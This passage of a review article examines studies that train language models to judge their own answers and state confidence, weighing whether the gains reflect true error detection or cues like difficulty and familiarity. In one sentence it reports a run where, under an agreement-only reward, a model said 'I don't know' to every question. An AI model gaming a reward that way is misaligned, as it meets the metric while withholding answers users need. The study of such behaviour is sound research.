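|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
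| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The improvement therefore extends to another model's errors, but it shrinks as models get larger. For the largest model, training on verdicts was only 0.7 points better than training on answers. The figures combine right and wrong solutions, so some of the gain could come from a change in the model's bias toward one verdict.

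A voting experiment controls better for difficulty because it compares answers to the same problem. Chen and colleagues sampled many answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and combined a majority vote with the model's own verdicts. After the model was trained on verdicts, adding them to the vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on Olympiad Bench, but had no effect on Minerva. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one extra problem out of 30. Without this training, adding the verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy. The gains are small but can't come from recognising hard problems. They could still come from answer length, for which the researchers report no control.

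In the last test, models had to continue from flawed partial reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems into opening passages of various lengths, with mistakes inserted. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer much more often than the original model or the one trained on answers, which barely improved on the original.

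This is the strongest evidence in the study. The errors came from another model, and the task was to recover partway through a solution, whereas the models had been trained only to give verdicts. Greater skill at mathematics doesn't explain the result, because the two kinds of training led to similar accuracy on ordinary problems (38.4% and 38.9% for the largest models). But the test scored only final answers, so a model could recover by ignoring the passage and starting again. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to find than a model's own. All the problems were mathematical, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to other subjects.

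### Learning to write more checks

Jang, Choi and colleagues found in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) that training a model only to state its confidence can change how it reasons. Two small open models attempted each of about 750 GSM8K problems ten times. The researchers then trained each model to state, for each problem, the percentage of its attempts that had been right. They scored only this percentage, not the reasoning or the answer.

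The models began to check more anyway. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of responses containing a self-check rose from under 1.5% to 20%. Checks were most common in low-confidence responses, which were also the longest.

It is less clear whether the checks fixed anything. Jang and colleagues say that nearly all corrected answers involved explicit checking, but they don't report how many checks left a wrong answer in place or changed a right answer to a wrong one. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, or about 35 more right answers out of 1,320. About 260 responses contained a check, so even if checking produced the whole gain, it added a net of one right answer for every seven or eight of those responses. Accuracy was about 69.2% after training on random labels, so correct labels seem to have helped, although a difference of 2 points could partly be noise.

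In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the model for its confidence before it reasoned and, when confidence was low, told it to try another approach. This added a net 106 correct answers across 226 low-confidence questions. The result does not show that the model's own checks work, because the researchers prompted the second attempt. In another of their tests, asking for confidence before the reasoning lowered accuracy, so the second attempt may have partly undone that harm.

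The model could not learn to detect a particular mistake from these labels, because every attempt at a problem got the same label. If 6 of 10 attempts were right, all 10 were labeled 60. The model's ratings were also about as well calibrated when it gave them before its reasoning, when there was no mistake yet to detect, as when it gave them afterward.

The ratings became more informative on new tasks. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 on GSM8K, from 0.54 to 0.73 on school science questions, and from 0.50 to 0.63 on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model improved less, and hardly at all on MATH-500.

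Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a similar drop in larger models. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 on GSM8K, but only from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones.

The training also failed to transfer to another form of the same judgement. Models trained to rate single answers got no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and models trained to make that choice got no better at rating single answers. A general improvement in recognising one's own errors should have helped with both tasks. Training on both together improved both in GPT-4.1-mini, but it left Llama 3.1 70B slightly worse at comparing questions than training on comparisons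 alone.

### Rewarding a model for knowing what it knows

The training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asks a model each TriviaQA question twice, in separate conversations. One prompt asks for the answer, and the other asks whether the model knows it. The reward depends on both replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

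A model with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 2p if it says it knows the answer and 1 if it says it doesn't, so saying it knows has the higher average reward when p is above 50%. The team also tried rewarding only agreement between the two replies. In one run with that reward, the model answered "I don't know" to every question, which made its statements that it didn't know true.

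The team created many copies of the model with small random changes to their parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that worked best, instead of calculating how to adjust it. In five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, d′ rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.75. A method designed for calibration raised AUROC only to 0.64, even though it cut the calibration error from 73.3% to 2.1%.

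The researchers then looked for heuristics that might explain the improvement, by testing the models on other material without further training on self-knowledge. For the smallest Qwen model, d′ changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 |
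| Questions in Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Invented facts | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| School science | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The gain also appeared in a new format, where the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The 3-billion-parameter model's choice to answer or decline matched its correctness 78% of the time, up from 60%. These tests make it unlikely that the model only learned which TriviaQA topics it was good at, or how to reply to one prompt.

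The test with invented facts may not have ruled out familiarity, as it was meant to. The team first taught the model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, after which it answered about 52% correctly. That suggests the test included both taught and untaught questions. If so, the model had already seen the questions it could answer, and it could have judged them by how familiar they looked, as people did with altered arithmetic problems. Showing the model some fictional questions without their answers would separate familiarity from knowledge.

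Difficulty could also still explain these results. The hypothetical check that used only difficulty had a d′ of about 1.3, higher than any of these models reached on TriviaQA. The model judged whether it knew the answer without seeing its own answer, so the training could improve its predictions of success but gave it no practice at finding errors in a finished answer.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

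*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to give better confidence ratings. Cacioli published the plan, including the conditions for stopping, before the experiment. Gemma answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and Cacioli set a target rating for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Although the title refers to consistency, the targets depended on correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a target of 5%.

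The plan kept only the 1,107 questions for which Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed under the published rules.

The filter was the likely cause. It had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so Gemma could do well in training by always writing 95%. Cacioli then trained it on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the original plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The AUROC was 0.701 for a measure based on the probabilities of Gemma's first word, and 0.501 in a control with the targets shuffled among questions.

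The rescued model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5 with almost no bias. The shuffled control shows that Gemma learned something related to its chance of success, but doesn't show what, because shuffling breaks the link between the targets and every possible cue, including difficulty. Cacioli acknowledges that Gemma may have learned surface features of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Those questions made up 85% of the training set.

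The ratings failed a test that compared questions of similar difficulty. They were all the same on easy questions and became less accurate on medium ones, and their improvement on hard ones was too uncertain to count. Gemma was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on only a few questions, so this is weak evidence against error detection, but the study offers no evidence that the ratings detect errors rather than difficulty.

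On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Gemma's accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, while its accuracy on new trivia questions fell by 7.5 points. The format of its replies also changed, which may explain part of the increase on MMLU. The shuffled control is of little help here because only 66 of its 498 replies contained an answer the software could read.

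### Firmly held wrong answers

Questions that a model consistently gets wrong can show what it has learned about its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. For each question, they compared the prediction with two quantities: the probability the model gave the right option, and how concentrated its probabilities were on any option. They defined the second as

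consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, which is highest when the model favours no option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 for a probe that read the prediction from the model's internal state. But on medical topics not in the training data, one Qwen model's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It gave high predictions for many questions on which it almost always chose the same wrong option.

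On arithmetic problems close to the training problems, the same model's predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models seem to have learned both a general way to estimate how consistent their answers were and how accurate they were on particular kinds of question. Only the ability to estimate consistency carried over to unfamiliar topics.

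A model that judges how consistent its own answers are uses its internal state, not just surface features. But it can't detect a wrong answer this way if it gives that answer consistently. Steyvers and colleagues found indirect evidence that consistency matters. Training GPT-4.1-mini on how often its answers agreed, without using their correctness, gave about the same AUROC as training on labels adjusted for accuracy. The adjustment mainly improved calibration.

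### Distinguishing error detection from a better cue

To test whether a model has learned to detect errors, researchers would have to make surface cues misleading. They could pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem, make the right ones longer, and carry each mistake through the later steps so that no two lines disagree. A model that had learned to reject long or inconsistent solutions would do badly, while one that had learned to check the steps would still reject a solution containing 12 × 8 = 86. It should then accept the solution once someone corrects that line and the steps that depend on it.

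To test confidence ratings, researchers could replace a wrong answer with the right one, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study of overconfidence, and compare how much the model's rating changes before and after training. If training had only taught the model to make better use of the question, the swap would not change the rating. If training had taught it to evaluate answers, the right answer should raise the rating more than an equally familiar wrong answer.

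In some cases, a model's verdicts would still not show whether it had checked the solutions. If all the wrong solutions in a test, and none of the correct ones, ended in a fraction, a model that rejected fractions would give the same verdicts as one that worked through each solution. A model that redoes a calculation and repeats its mistake will also accept the wrong answer, just as it would if it had skipped the check and gone by how settled the answer seemed.

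In such cases, researchers would need to change the model's internal signals. If a trained model really redoes 12 × 8, replacing its internal result of 96 with 86 should make it accept a solution that gives 86, even though the text is the same. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* found that applying only the largest 10% of the parameter changes to the smallest Qwen model produced about three quarters of the improvement in d′. This narrows down where the improvement lies, but those parameters could be tracking the question's difficulty, its familiarity or the strength of the model's knowledge.
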